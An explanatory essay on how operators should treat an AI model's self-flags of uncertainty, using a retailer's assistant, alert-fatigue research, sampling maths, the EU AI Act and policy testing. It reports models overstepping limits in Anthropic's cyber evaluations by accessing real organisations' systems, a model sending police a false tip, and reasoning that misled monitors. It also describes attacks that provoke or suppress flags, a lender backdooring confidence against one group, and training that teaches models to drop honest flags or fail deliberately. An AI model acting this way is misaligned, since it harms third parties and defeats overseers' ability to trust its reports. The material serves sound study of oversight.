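Even within hospitals, evidence about one kind of warning may not apply to another. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) insist on treating software alerts separately from patient-monitor alarms because the two have different sources and call for different responses. A flag that a model raises about its own answer differs from both even more than they differ from each other.

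A prescribing alert interrupts a busy doctor and challenges a decision she has just made. The retailer's reviewer has no other task and no stake in the answer, so he may be more willing to act on a flag. But he is probably more exposed to automation bias, because overriding a flag means accepting the machine's answer, while a doctor who overrides an alert goes back to her own judgment.

Hospital alerts also usually name a specific danger, such as an allergy to penicillin. A flag that only reports 40% confidence gives the reviewer nothing specific to check, and the junior doctors found ambiguous alerts especially tiring. Newton and colleagues believe their participants had used only rule-based alerts. They suggest that more accurate AI-based alerts might lead busy staff to make the opposite error and accept them automatically. The retailer's reviewers would then reject sound answers because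 the assistant had flagged them.

The retailer therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to override 49% or 96% of flags just because doctors do. The finding that people respond less to repetitive or irrelevant alerts is the most likely to carry over, because it appears in both the New York records and the Australian interviews and doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. The retailer would have to study its own reviewers to learn how quickly their attention declines and whether it falls far enough to pass the 9% limit.

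## Silent logging: delivering the output and recording the flag

Silent logging delivers the flagged output unchanged and records the flag where the user can't see it. It needs no reviewers, so alert fatigue can't undermine it. But it doesn't stop any faulty outputs from reaching users, so the retailer would lose as much each day as it would with no flag. As a permanent policy, silent logging therefore suits services whose mistakes do little harm.

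With silent logging alone, nobody has committed to reading the flagged answers. A trial period looks the same to customers, but it has an end date and a question to settle, such as whether enough flags are true to justify reviewing them. In delayed review, a person reads every flagged answer after the customer has received it and corrects the wrong ones. If the assistant tells a customer on Monday that she has thirty days to return her headphones, and an employee writes on Tuesday to correct that to fourteen, she can still return them in time. A $4 delayed review pays for itself if corrections prevent more than 17.5% of the loss from wrong answers.

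### What the log is for

Operators can use the log to learn how precise the model's flags are before they affect anyone, which is why DataRobot's ready-made rules leave predictions unchanged. The log can also show that an update has made the assistant worse. If faults rose from 5% to 10% of outputs and the model kept flagging the same share of faulty outputs and the same share of sound ones, the number of flags per day would rise from 875 to 1,250. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 60.

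But Feng and colleagues found that an update can also change how often a model flags its own faults. If faults doubled while the share that the model flagged fell from 80% to 42.5%, the number of flags would stay at 875 a day, but customers would receive 575 unflagged faults a day instead of 100. Checking a random sample of 60 unflagged outputs a day would reveal the change. Over three days, the checks would normally find about two faults, compared with about eleven after such an update.

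The same caution applies when developers compare models by counting flags raised from outside the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but the lower count could partly reflect behaviour that is harder to detect.

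Finally, a log can help the retailer find a common cause of many flags. Suppose 70 flags a day come from questions about one product page, which gives the returns period as fourteen days in one paragraph and thirty in another. Correcting the page would do more good than reviewing 70 answers every day. To group flags like this, the retailer has to record the question, the answer, the reason for the flag, the documents the assistant read and the model version.

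### Checking a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs

The log contains flags, not verdicts, so someone has to check some of the outputs. The number of checks depends on how exact the estimate must be. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an operator needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For flagged outputs, the retailer might want to know the precision to within five percentage points. That takes at most 385 checks, which is the formula's answer when p is 50%. The same number would be far too few for unflagged outputs, because 385 of them would contain about four faults, which is consistent with anything from 26 to 240 missed faults a day. If the retailer expects about 1.1% of unflagged outputs to be faulty and wants to know that figure to within half a percentage point, it needs about 1,670 checks.

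Suppose it checks 56 flagged and 240 unflagged outputs a day for a week, which costs $8,288, and gets these results:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 392 | 1,680 |
| Faults found | 179 | 18 |
| Share faulty | 46% | 1.1% |
| Plausible range | 41% to 51% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| Estimated faults per day | 400 | 98 |

The model therefore flags about 80% of its faults. Taking the 400 as given, the plausible range is about 72% to 87%, which is wide because the 1,680 checks found only 18 missed faults. The retailer mustn't simply pool the two columns. Together they contain 197 faults in 2,072 outputs, or 9.5%, which is nearly twice the assistant's real fault rate because flagged outputs are overrepresented in the sample.

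The people checking outputs shouldn't know which ones were flagged, since that could influence their verdicts. If they wrongly called even 1% of the sound unflagged outputs faulty, they would add about 17 false faults to the 18 real ones and nearly double the estimate of missed faults. A second person should therefore confirm every fault found among the unflagged outputs.

The retailer needn't wait a week before using the flag. If 26 of the first day's 56 flagged outputs turn out to be faulty, the flag's precision is probably between 33% and 60%. Reviewing flagged outputs is worthwhile at any precision above 8%, so the retailer can start reviewing them the next morning and continue sampling the unflagged ones. Each extra day of silent logging would cost it the $16,500 that reviewing saves.

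### Anthropic's unread transcripts

A log is useful only if someone reads it. In 2026, Anthropic found serious incidents in transcripts that had gone unread for months. The transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

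According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It examined 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

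In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group. In all four incidents, the models had written something during the run that should have interested a reader:

| Model | What it wrote or tried | What it did next | When Anthropic found the run |
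|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it | Continued after the command failed, and tried to give up seven more times | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised that its target was a real system | Continued | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued | July |
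| Internal research model | Concluded that its target was a real company outside the exercise | Stopped | July |

Only some of these statements are clear self-flags. Opus 4.7, for instance, recognised that the system was real but mostly assumed that it had permission. These were tests of models running without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic hadn't adopted silent logging as a policy for a live service. But the effect was much the same as silent logging, because the software recorded the warning signs and let the work go on.

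Sampling was part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. A random sample of 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Samples are good for estimating how common ordinary faults are, but an operator has to search every record to find a rare and serious one.

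Anthropic later did this on a much larger scale. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million with such signs. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The retailer could also automatically search every record, flagged or not, for large refunds or questions about dangerous products.

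Searching only for admissions would have been less effective. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of the same evidence to come from real systems when Anthropic showed it to them one piece at a time. A monitor also flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning than when it couldn't. Anthropic had first concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, but later said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

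The January run suggests another remedy, which is to make the model's signal take effect. The early Opus 4.6 had a command for ending the task, but a configuration error disabled it. In a later experiment, Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and offered the model an approved way to abandon a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model took this option within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. A working command might have ended the January run before it did any harm.

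### Whether a recorded flag makes the operator answerable

Suppose the retailer's software logs a flag on "thirty days" but delivers the answer, and the customer loses her refund. The argument for holding the retailer answerable has four premises:

1. The retailer decided beforehand that its software would deliver flagged answers.
2. The flag was a warning that this answer was much more likely than usual to be wrong.
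3. The retailer could have checked or withheld the answer for less than the expected loss from delivering it.
4. An operator that has such a warning, and could act on it that cheaply but doesn't, is answerable for the harm that follows.

The retailer might dispute the second premise by arguing that nobody saw the flag. That defence is weak if the retailer chose to collect flags but assigned nobody to read them. It is stronger during a short trial, when the retailer doesn't yet know whether its flags indicate real faults.

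People outside a company may also blame it for the delay. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Neither account mentions the model flagging the tip, so the complaint concerns slow detection rather than an ignored warning.

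A more serious objection is that most flags are false. Most of the retailer's are, but the argument requires only a warning, and a 46% chance of error is a substantial one. The objection succeeds only if precision is low enough to make the third premise false. If only 2% of flags were true, the retailer would spend $200 on reviews for each $50 loss it prevented, and delivering the answers would be reasonable. At these costs, the break-even precision is 8%, as before, provided that the retailer counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

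An operator therefore has to measure the precision of its flags rather than assume they are usually wrong, and its reviewers have to be right when they dismiss one. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automated flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Even if delivering the output was reasonable, that doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The retailer might not be at fault for not reviewing a flag that is right 2% of the time, but it might still owe the customer the refund its assistant promised.

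Operators could also take the argument as a reason to record nothing, since a log can later be used as evidence against them. This would do little to reduce their moral responsibility, because a retailer that switches off a cheap and useful warning has also made a decision that exposes its customers to more faults. Some operators will also be legally required to keep logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

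The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that answers questions about returns would probably fall outside that category. But if the retailer used a similar model to screen job applicants, it would be the "deployer" of a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The deployer must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities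 without undue delay, and suspend use. Providers must build systems that record events (Article 12) and that people can oversee (Article 14), and must correct systems that don't comply (Article 20).

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national enforcement arrangements.

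The deployer's duties only partly support the argument about answerability. Article 26 doesn't mention self-flags, and a single low confidence score would hardly require a company to suspend its system. Suspension might be required if the log showed that the model repeatedly flagged its assessments of applicants from one ethnic group, and checks confirmed that many of those assessments were wrong. Article 26 doesn't specify whether an unread log gives a deployer "reason to consider" that a risk exists. But if the provider's instructions say to check the flags, a deployer that never opens the log will struggle to show that it monitored the system.

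IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that proving human oversight takes more than an organisational chart. A company should be able to show who reviews the system, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next. For silent logging, this means naming someone to read the log and setting the number or kind of flags that requires action.

Six months is also a short time to keep records that nobody is reading. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have a January transcript by August, when Anthropic found its fourth incident.

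Whatever the Act requires, the customer could still bring an ordinary claim against the retailer for her lost refund. She could use the log to help show that the retailer had been warned, and the audit results to show how seriously it should have taken the warning.

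## How flags can be gamed

A flag affects whether a customer gets an answer, who checks that answer and who pays for the check, so some people have a reason to influence the flag. Gaming a flag means making it appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to whether the output is faulty.

An outsider might provoke flags to run up the retailer's costs, or suppress one to get a refund she isn't owed. An operator might want its model to look unsure about people the operator would rather not serve, and employees might want fewer flags because their bonuses depend on it. Training can also push a model to flag too little or too much, even if nobody intends that.

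### Provoking flags

Suppose the share of the retailer's sound outputs that get flagged rises from 5% to 20%. The retailer would then have 1,900 false flags and 400 true ones a day, for a total of 2,300. Precision would fall from 46% to 17%, and the reviews would take 153 hours a day instead of 58. The three reviewers can complete 960 cases a day, so the backlog would grow by 1,340 a day unless the retailer kept about eight people on duty around the clock.

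To do this, outsiders would need to send only 1,500 of the day's 10,000 messages, about one a minute, if every one drew a sound answer that the model falsely flagged. Each message costs the sender almost nothing and the retailer $4. Honest customers would wait behind the false cases, and reviewers who saw mostly false flags might start to miss the true ones.

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether small changes to a model's input could lower the confidence it states. The most effective attack cut average confidence by nearly 30 percentage points. Most attacks lowered the average much less because they left the confidence in many answers unchanged. When confidence did fall, it typically fell by about 20 points. That would take an answer from 99% to 79%, well below the retailer's threshold of 92%.

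The attacks also changed many answers, and in some settings they changed every answer that had been right. Some of the drop in confidence was therefore justified, because low confidence correctly flags an answer that an attack has made wrong. Most defences failed, and rewording the input before the model read it also changed the model's confidence on ordinary requests. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old, but smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B gave similar results.

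Some people provoke flags to get better service. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a costlier one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is too low. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, altered images to make the cheap model less confident when answering questions about them. In most settings, nearly every request then went to the costlier model. In one cascade, set to pass on 10% of requests, accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. The user gets a better answer at the operator's expense, and an operator who monitored only accuracy would think the service had improved. Simple ways of cleaning up the images, such as compressing them, did not restore normal behaviour.

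The retailer's customers could have a similar motive. If they learn that a person handles flagged questions, some may try to confuse the assistant just to reach that person. A button for requesting a human would remove the reason to do so.

### Suppressing flags

An attacker can cause the same loss with far fewer messages by suppressing flags than by provoking them. A provoked flag costs the retailer $4, but one missing flag could let through an $800 refund that the customer isn't owed. Suppression is also harder to notice, because an unflagged fault looks like a sound output in the log.

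Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise confidence. They expect such attacks to have less room to raise it, because models are already highly confident. That is true of the average answer, but confidence in an answer that starts at 40% can rise a lot, and a dishonest customer would most want to get answers like that accepted.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in which a separate module, rather than the model's own flag, decides whether to pass a request on. Some attacks made the system accept wrong answers from the cheap model, which cut accuracy by up to 84.6% of its original level. Others made it pass requests on unnecessarily, which raised the token cost by up to 148.9%. In one cascade, the module made the right decision 86.5% of the time before an attack and 18% during it. Attacks built for one cascade also worked, less strongly, on cascades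 made of other models. The accuracy of one that used commercial models fell from 93.5% to 76%.

Filters that look for suspicious text either missed most attacks or interfered with many ordinary requests. The strictest setting Sun and colleagues tried stopped about 80% of attacks but interfered with 46% of ordinary requests. A gentler filter interfered with at most 6.5% of ordinary requests but stopped only about a quarter of attacks. Even on a day with no attacks, the strictest setting would disrupt about 4,550 of the retailer's requests.

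A detector trained for the purpose did better in *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study covers routers, which choose between a cheap and a costly model before either answers, so no self-flag is involved. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker aims to raise costs, lower quality or send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. The detector was over 99% accurate against existing attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests. It could still wrongly flag up to 250 of the retailer's requests on a quiet day, so the retailer should slow suspicious requests down rather than block them.

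Sun and colleagues also advise operators to watch for unusual rises in escalation and to test their systems under attack. The retailer's alert at 60 flags an hour would catch the flood described above, which averages 96. But counting flags won't reveal any that someone has suppressed. For refunds, the retailer needs a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, such as software that compares each proposed refund with the order record.

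### Operators who manufacture uncertainty

An operator can also game its own system. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence in their cases, then sends them into a slow review with burdensome requirements until many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the delays look like caution.

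The paper proves that, given any feed-forward network (a standard type of neural network), someone can build another that behaves identically except on a chosen range of inputs, where they can alter its confidence at will. The construction in the proof is cumbersome, so the researchers also developed a practical version called Mirage, which retrains a model to be less confident about a chosen group while still predicting the right outcome. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, and accuracy on the targeted group didn't fall either, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

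A calibration check can expose the deception. An auditor takes a reference set of cases with known outcomes, sorts them into bands by the model's confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence for each of 100 targeted applicants in the set but is right about 94 of them. If the band around 60% contains only these cases, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 34 percentage points. If it also contains 100 other cases in which the model is right 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 17 points. The gap in the loan test was 11 points.

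The auditor has to examine each band because a small group barely affects the average calibration error, which rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points in the loan test. The reference set must also include enough people from the targeted group, because detection became less reliable as the researchers removed them. An auditor therefore shouldn't let a lender it distrusts choose the reference set.

A gap doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often miscalibrated by accident. The check also wouldn't catch a lender that didn't change its model but applied a stricter threshold to some applicants. To find that, the auditor would have to compare how many sound decisions each group loses.

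The cryptographic part of Confidential Guardian deals with a lender that won't reveal its model and might invent the confidence scores it gives the auditor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The lender first commits to one model, so it can't substitute another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the scores for the auditor's cases and that the gap in every band is within an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

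Both the proof and the calibration check are needed. The lender could prove that it ran its model correctly even if the false uncertainty were built into the model, and a calibration check is worthless if the lender invented the scores.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and an estimated 333 seconds for a model that predicts age from photographs, so checking 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days. The researchers didn't test large language models, which would take much more computation to check. An auditor of the retailer's assistant might do better to submit unannounced test questions through the public service.

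### Whether training teaches a model to stop flagging

A model doesn't need a motive for its flags to become misleading. Training could be enough, according to this argument:

1. The developer discards flagged outputs or scores them lower than the same outputs without a flag.
2. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.
3. A model can drop the flag without fixing the fault, and dropping it is easier to learn.
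4. Flags therefore become rarer while the faults remain.

Different rewards lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. A flag costs nothing, even on a sound output.
2. An unflagged fault lowers the score.
3. Flagging everything therefore never scores worse than flagging selectively, and it requires no judgment.
4. Training therefore produces a model that flags everything.

If the retailer's assistant flagged every output, its flag precision would be 5%, the same as the share of outputs that are faulty, and the flag would carry no information.

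The two arguments are compatible because they assume different penalties for flagging. If the reward ignores flags, neither argument applies, and flagging may become more or less frequent, as Feng and colleagues found.

The first argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar case about training that rewards only correct outcomes. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) cites reports of opposite problems, such as refusals that eroded under standard training and an "abstention trap". It also explains why a model may get stuck. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but in this kind of training the penalty's effect can fade along with the reward signal, so neither brings the model back.

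*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the clearest experiments. In one, a small model solving school mathematics problems received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. It abstained on 1% to 3% of problems when the penalty was low and on 99% or more when it was high, with the switch somewhere between penalties of about 3 and 9. With a penalty of 9, a model should still answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This model had been right 70% of the time when it answered, and some of the problems were probably easy for it, but it stopped answering almost all the problems.

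Another experiment is closer to flagging, although the models labeled supplied programs, rather than their own output, as correct or buggy. "Buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. "Correct" always earned its reward, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. One model's inputs exposed a bug 73.5% of the time. If both verdicts were worth 1 point, that model would average 0.735 points for reporting a bug and 1 point for calling the same buggy program correct. To break even, a confirmed bug would have to be worth 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times as much as a "correct" verdict.

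When training rewarded a confirmed bug about 1.3 times as much as "correct", the model almost stopped reporting bugs. At about 2.7 times, it kept reporting them and recognised correct programs about as often as before. At about 4.1 times, it reported 93% of buggy programs but recognised only 45% of correct ones, down from 80% before the training. Each result comes from a single run, but a second model showed the same pattern.

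Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models on logic puzzles where falsely claiming that a conclusion followed could earn more reward than honestly denying it. In the models that stopped giving the honest verdict, a probe of their internal activity could still distinguish puzzles where the conclusion followed from those where it did not, so training had not removed the information needed for an honest report.

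Even moderate rewards may be wrong for a particular operator. TruthRL's rewards fix the threshold for abstaining at 50% (*TIAR*, 2026), well below the retailer's 88%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for abstaining that rises during training if the model abstains too rarely and falls if it abstains too often. The reward also depends on the model's estimated ability to answer each question. Without that adjustment, training might correct the overall abstention rate while the model declined the wrong questions.

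### Keeping the rewards apart

The main reply to both arguments is that a developer can reward reports separately from the task. OpenAI's confession training does this, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, and the first premise of the first argument no longer holds. The training rewards the confession for accuracy, so a false flag should lower the confession's reward, and the first premise of the opposite argument no longer holds either.

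The separation also has to keep the reward for reporting from corrupting the answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes models rewarded for stating their confidence accurately. The experiment counted abstentions as wrong answers, and some models learned to collect the reward by abstaining, which guaranteed that they would be wrong.

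A model rewarded for accurate confidence reports can sometimes get more reward by failing on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60% gets 0.76 on average. If it abstains and reports 0%, it gets 1. The developer can prevent this by adding a large enough reward for right answers, or by using the reward for reporting to train only the report. In the experiments, models generally abstained less under reward schemes where deliberate failure didn't increase their total reward.

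The reward for reporting must also depend on a real check. In the logic experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for confirmed reports with a random reward that had the same initial average value. With the reward set just below break-even, all four models trained with the check gave the honest verdict less often at first but recovered, and ended up giving it on 68% to 85% of the puzzles that called for it. All four models trained with random rewards stopped giving it. The check encouraged the models to produce better evidence, so honest reports earned more reward as training went on.

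The separation could still break down after release. The retailer might pass customers' ratings to its supplier to train the next version. Customers who had to wait for a reviewer, or got no answer, will probably give lower ratings, so training would again penalize flagging. Even if the retailer left those ratings out, it could create the same pressure against flagging by choosing the supplier whose model raises the fewest flags. None of these experiments followed a live service through several updates, so the strength of that pressure is unknown.

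### Staff judged on the flag rate

Employees can face the same incentives. Suppose the manager in charge of the assistant gets a bonus for halving the number of flags. He could correct the product pages that confuse the assistant, but it would be quicker to have the software ignore every other flag. Reported flags would fall by 50% and the company would save $1,750 a day in reviews, but another 200 faulty answers would get through, at a cost of $10,000.

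He could also do it less visibly by telling the assistant to be more confident, and he might even believe he had improved it. Obadinma and Zhu found that adding instructions about confidence to a prompt greatly shifted the confidence that models stated.

If the manager's bonus depended only on missed faults, he could have the assistant flag all 10,000 outputs. It would miss no faults, but the reviews would cost $40,000 a day. The retailer should therefore judge him on the combined cost of reviews and faults. Assuming reviewers catch every fault they see, that cost is $8,500 a day with the original flag and $16,750 if the software ignores half the flags. Someone else should choose the sample of unflagged outputs used to estimate missed faults, because the manager could pick easy ones to lower the estimate.

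## Choosing and testing a policy

An operator can combine the four responses into one sequence. By the calculations so far, the retailer's cheapest way to handle a flagged answer is this:

1. Hold the answer and log the flag.
2. Discard the answer and draw one more from the original question.
3. If the new answer also carries a flag, send it to a reviewer.
4. If no reviewer responds within 15 minutes, withhold the answer and link to the returns policy.

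If reviewers respond in time and catch every fault they see, this costs $7,912 a day, including the $5,000 lost to missed faults, compared with $8,500 for sending every flag straight to a reviewer.

The last step has to work when everything before it has failed, so it can't depend on the model or on an employee being available. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, describes a similar sequence for machine learning in general. A simpler model takes over from the main one, then fixed rules replace the simpler model, and finally the system abstains or calls a person. SE-ML advises developers to put the routing in ordinary software, so that its behaviour is predictable, and to test each fallback as carefully as the main model, because an untested fallback may fail when the operator needs it.

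### Questions that decide the order

The policy should depend most on whether the action has already happened. If it has, as with the mistaken $80 refund, the software should stop any further steps and check the record instead of retrying.

Next, the operator considers whether the harm can be undone. If it can, the operator can compare costs using the threshold formula. For severe harm, *RADE* proposes a fixed limit on its probability instead of a price. The operator first rules out every policy that makes, say, a serious clinical error too likely, then compares the value and cost of the rest. Otherwise, large enough savings on reviews could offset a few serious injuries. The earlier calculation that priced a swelling charging case at $10,000 would allow this tradeoff.

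*RADE* also gives a reason to compare policies by value minus cost rather than value per dollar. Suppose one system completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, another completes 90% at 10 cents, and each correct completion is worth $1. The first system returns $20 per dollar spent and the second $9, but the first gains 19 cents per request and the second gains 80 cents. An operator that looked only at value per dollar would choose the first system, even though it fails on 80% of requests.

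How much the software can settle without a person depends on whether an independent check is available. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts tasks by how much harm an undetected error would do and by whether software can test for it mechanically. When an error would do serious harm, a mechanical test is mandatory if one exists, and otherwise a person must review the output. A model's check of its own work is enough only when little is at stake, as with a draft summary.

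Finally, the operator has to know how long the user can wait and whether a reviewer likely to do better than the model on this case is free within that time. If no such reviewer is available, the operator should leave escalation out of the sequence, because it would only delay an abstention.

### What products and operating guides do

In July 2026, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, introduced a system of this kind for agents that sort reports of bugs and other issues. The agent rates its confidence in each change, such as adding a label or closing an issue, as high, medium or low. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four settings:

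| Setting | What the software applies without asking |
|---|---|
| Full control | Nothing |
| Cautious (the default) | High-confidence changes |
| Balanced | Routine, clear-cut changes |
| Full automation | Everything except changes the agent flags as uncertain |

These changes are easy to reverse, since anyone with access can remove a label or reopen an issue. GitHub also warns that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can bypass the approval step. To ensure that a change waits for approval, an operator must restrict the agent's permissions.

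Microsoft recommends different thresholds for different kinds of information in Azure Content Understanding, a service that extracts data from documents. In its example, an invoice goes to a person if the confidence in the total is below 0.80. A comments field could have a lower threshold, and a contract's end date a higher one. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) tells customers to recalibrate these thresholds whenever they switch models. It also advises against GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano for work that relies on confidence scores, because the quality of the scores dropped significantly with them.

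OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* relies less on the model's own flags. It recommends bringing in a person when the agent exceeds a limit on retries or is about to do something sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as authorising a large refund. Developers rate each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based partly on whether its effects can be reversed. These rules apply whether or not the model raises a flag, so they can stop some faults that the model misses. Operators of Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, can also stop some of these faults by setting a rule that escalates a conversation when a customer asks the same question twice.

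Products also differ in what they do when nobody responds. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, waits thirty seconds for comments on its plan and then goes ahead by default, while GitHub keeps a held change as a suggestion for someone to accept or decline. Going ahead is reasonable for a plan if someone will review the resulting code, but it would be a bad default for a refund.

### Testing a policy with READY

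GitHub and OpenAI don't report how many faults these rules stop, so an operator has to measure this on its own cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing so, developed at Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

The operator first defines success for the task, which may require only a right answer or may also require following certain procedures. The operator then runs the agent on a representative set of cases without human help, recording the agent's confidence and whether it succeeded, and compares policies on half of the cases, keeping the other half for a final test.

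For a policy that accepts confident outputs and sends the rest to a person, the reliability of the whole system is

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is coverage, a is the success rate of outputs accepted without review, and h is the reviewer's success rate. The operator wants the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target, which is the one with the fewest reviews if every review costs the same.

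The operator then freezes the policy and applies it to the other half of the cases. The policy qualifies only if a lower bound on its reliability, which allows for luck in the sample, meets the target. If the policy fails, the operator can adjust the threshold but needs new cases for the next test, because reusing the same ones would fit the policy to the test.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 systems and 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical records. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", with a percentage confidence. The reliability target was 76%, but to leave a margin, the researchers chose policies that reached 81% on the first half of the cases.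 Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

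GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more reviews, mainly because its confidence was less informative. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Across all 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy and needed few reviews, but it failed because its lower bound was below 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and no threshold among them met the target without sending every case to a person. Widely spaced confidence levels affect the other comparisons too. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the most informative confidence, but 61.9% of its cases needed review because the nearest threshold it could use was far stricter than necessary. Wide spacing may also explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4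 and Sonnet 5.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time on every case sent to them, so no policy could be more than 90% reliable. As described earlier, though, the cases a model finds hard may also be hard for people, reviewers may tire, and a queue may delay their answers. The assumption also strongly affects the comparison between the two systems. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would need to send 68.8% of cases for review and Sonnet 5 would need to send 41.6%. If reviewers were always right, the figures would be nearly equal, at 27.2% and 25.6%.

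To make the assumption easier to check, Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify. That rate is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare those figures with its own reviewers' record.

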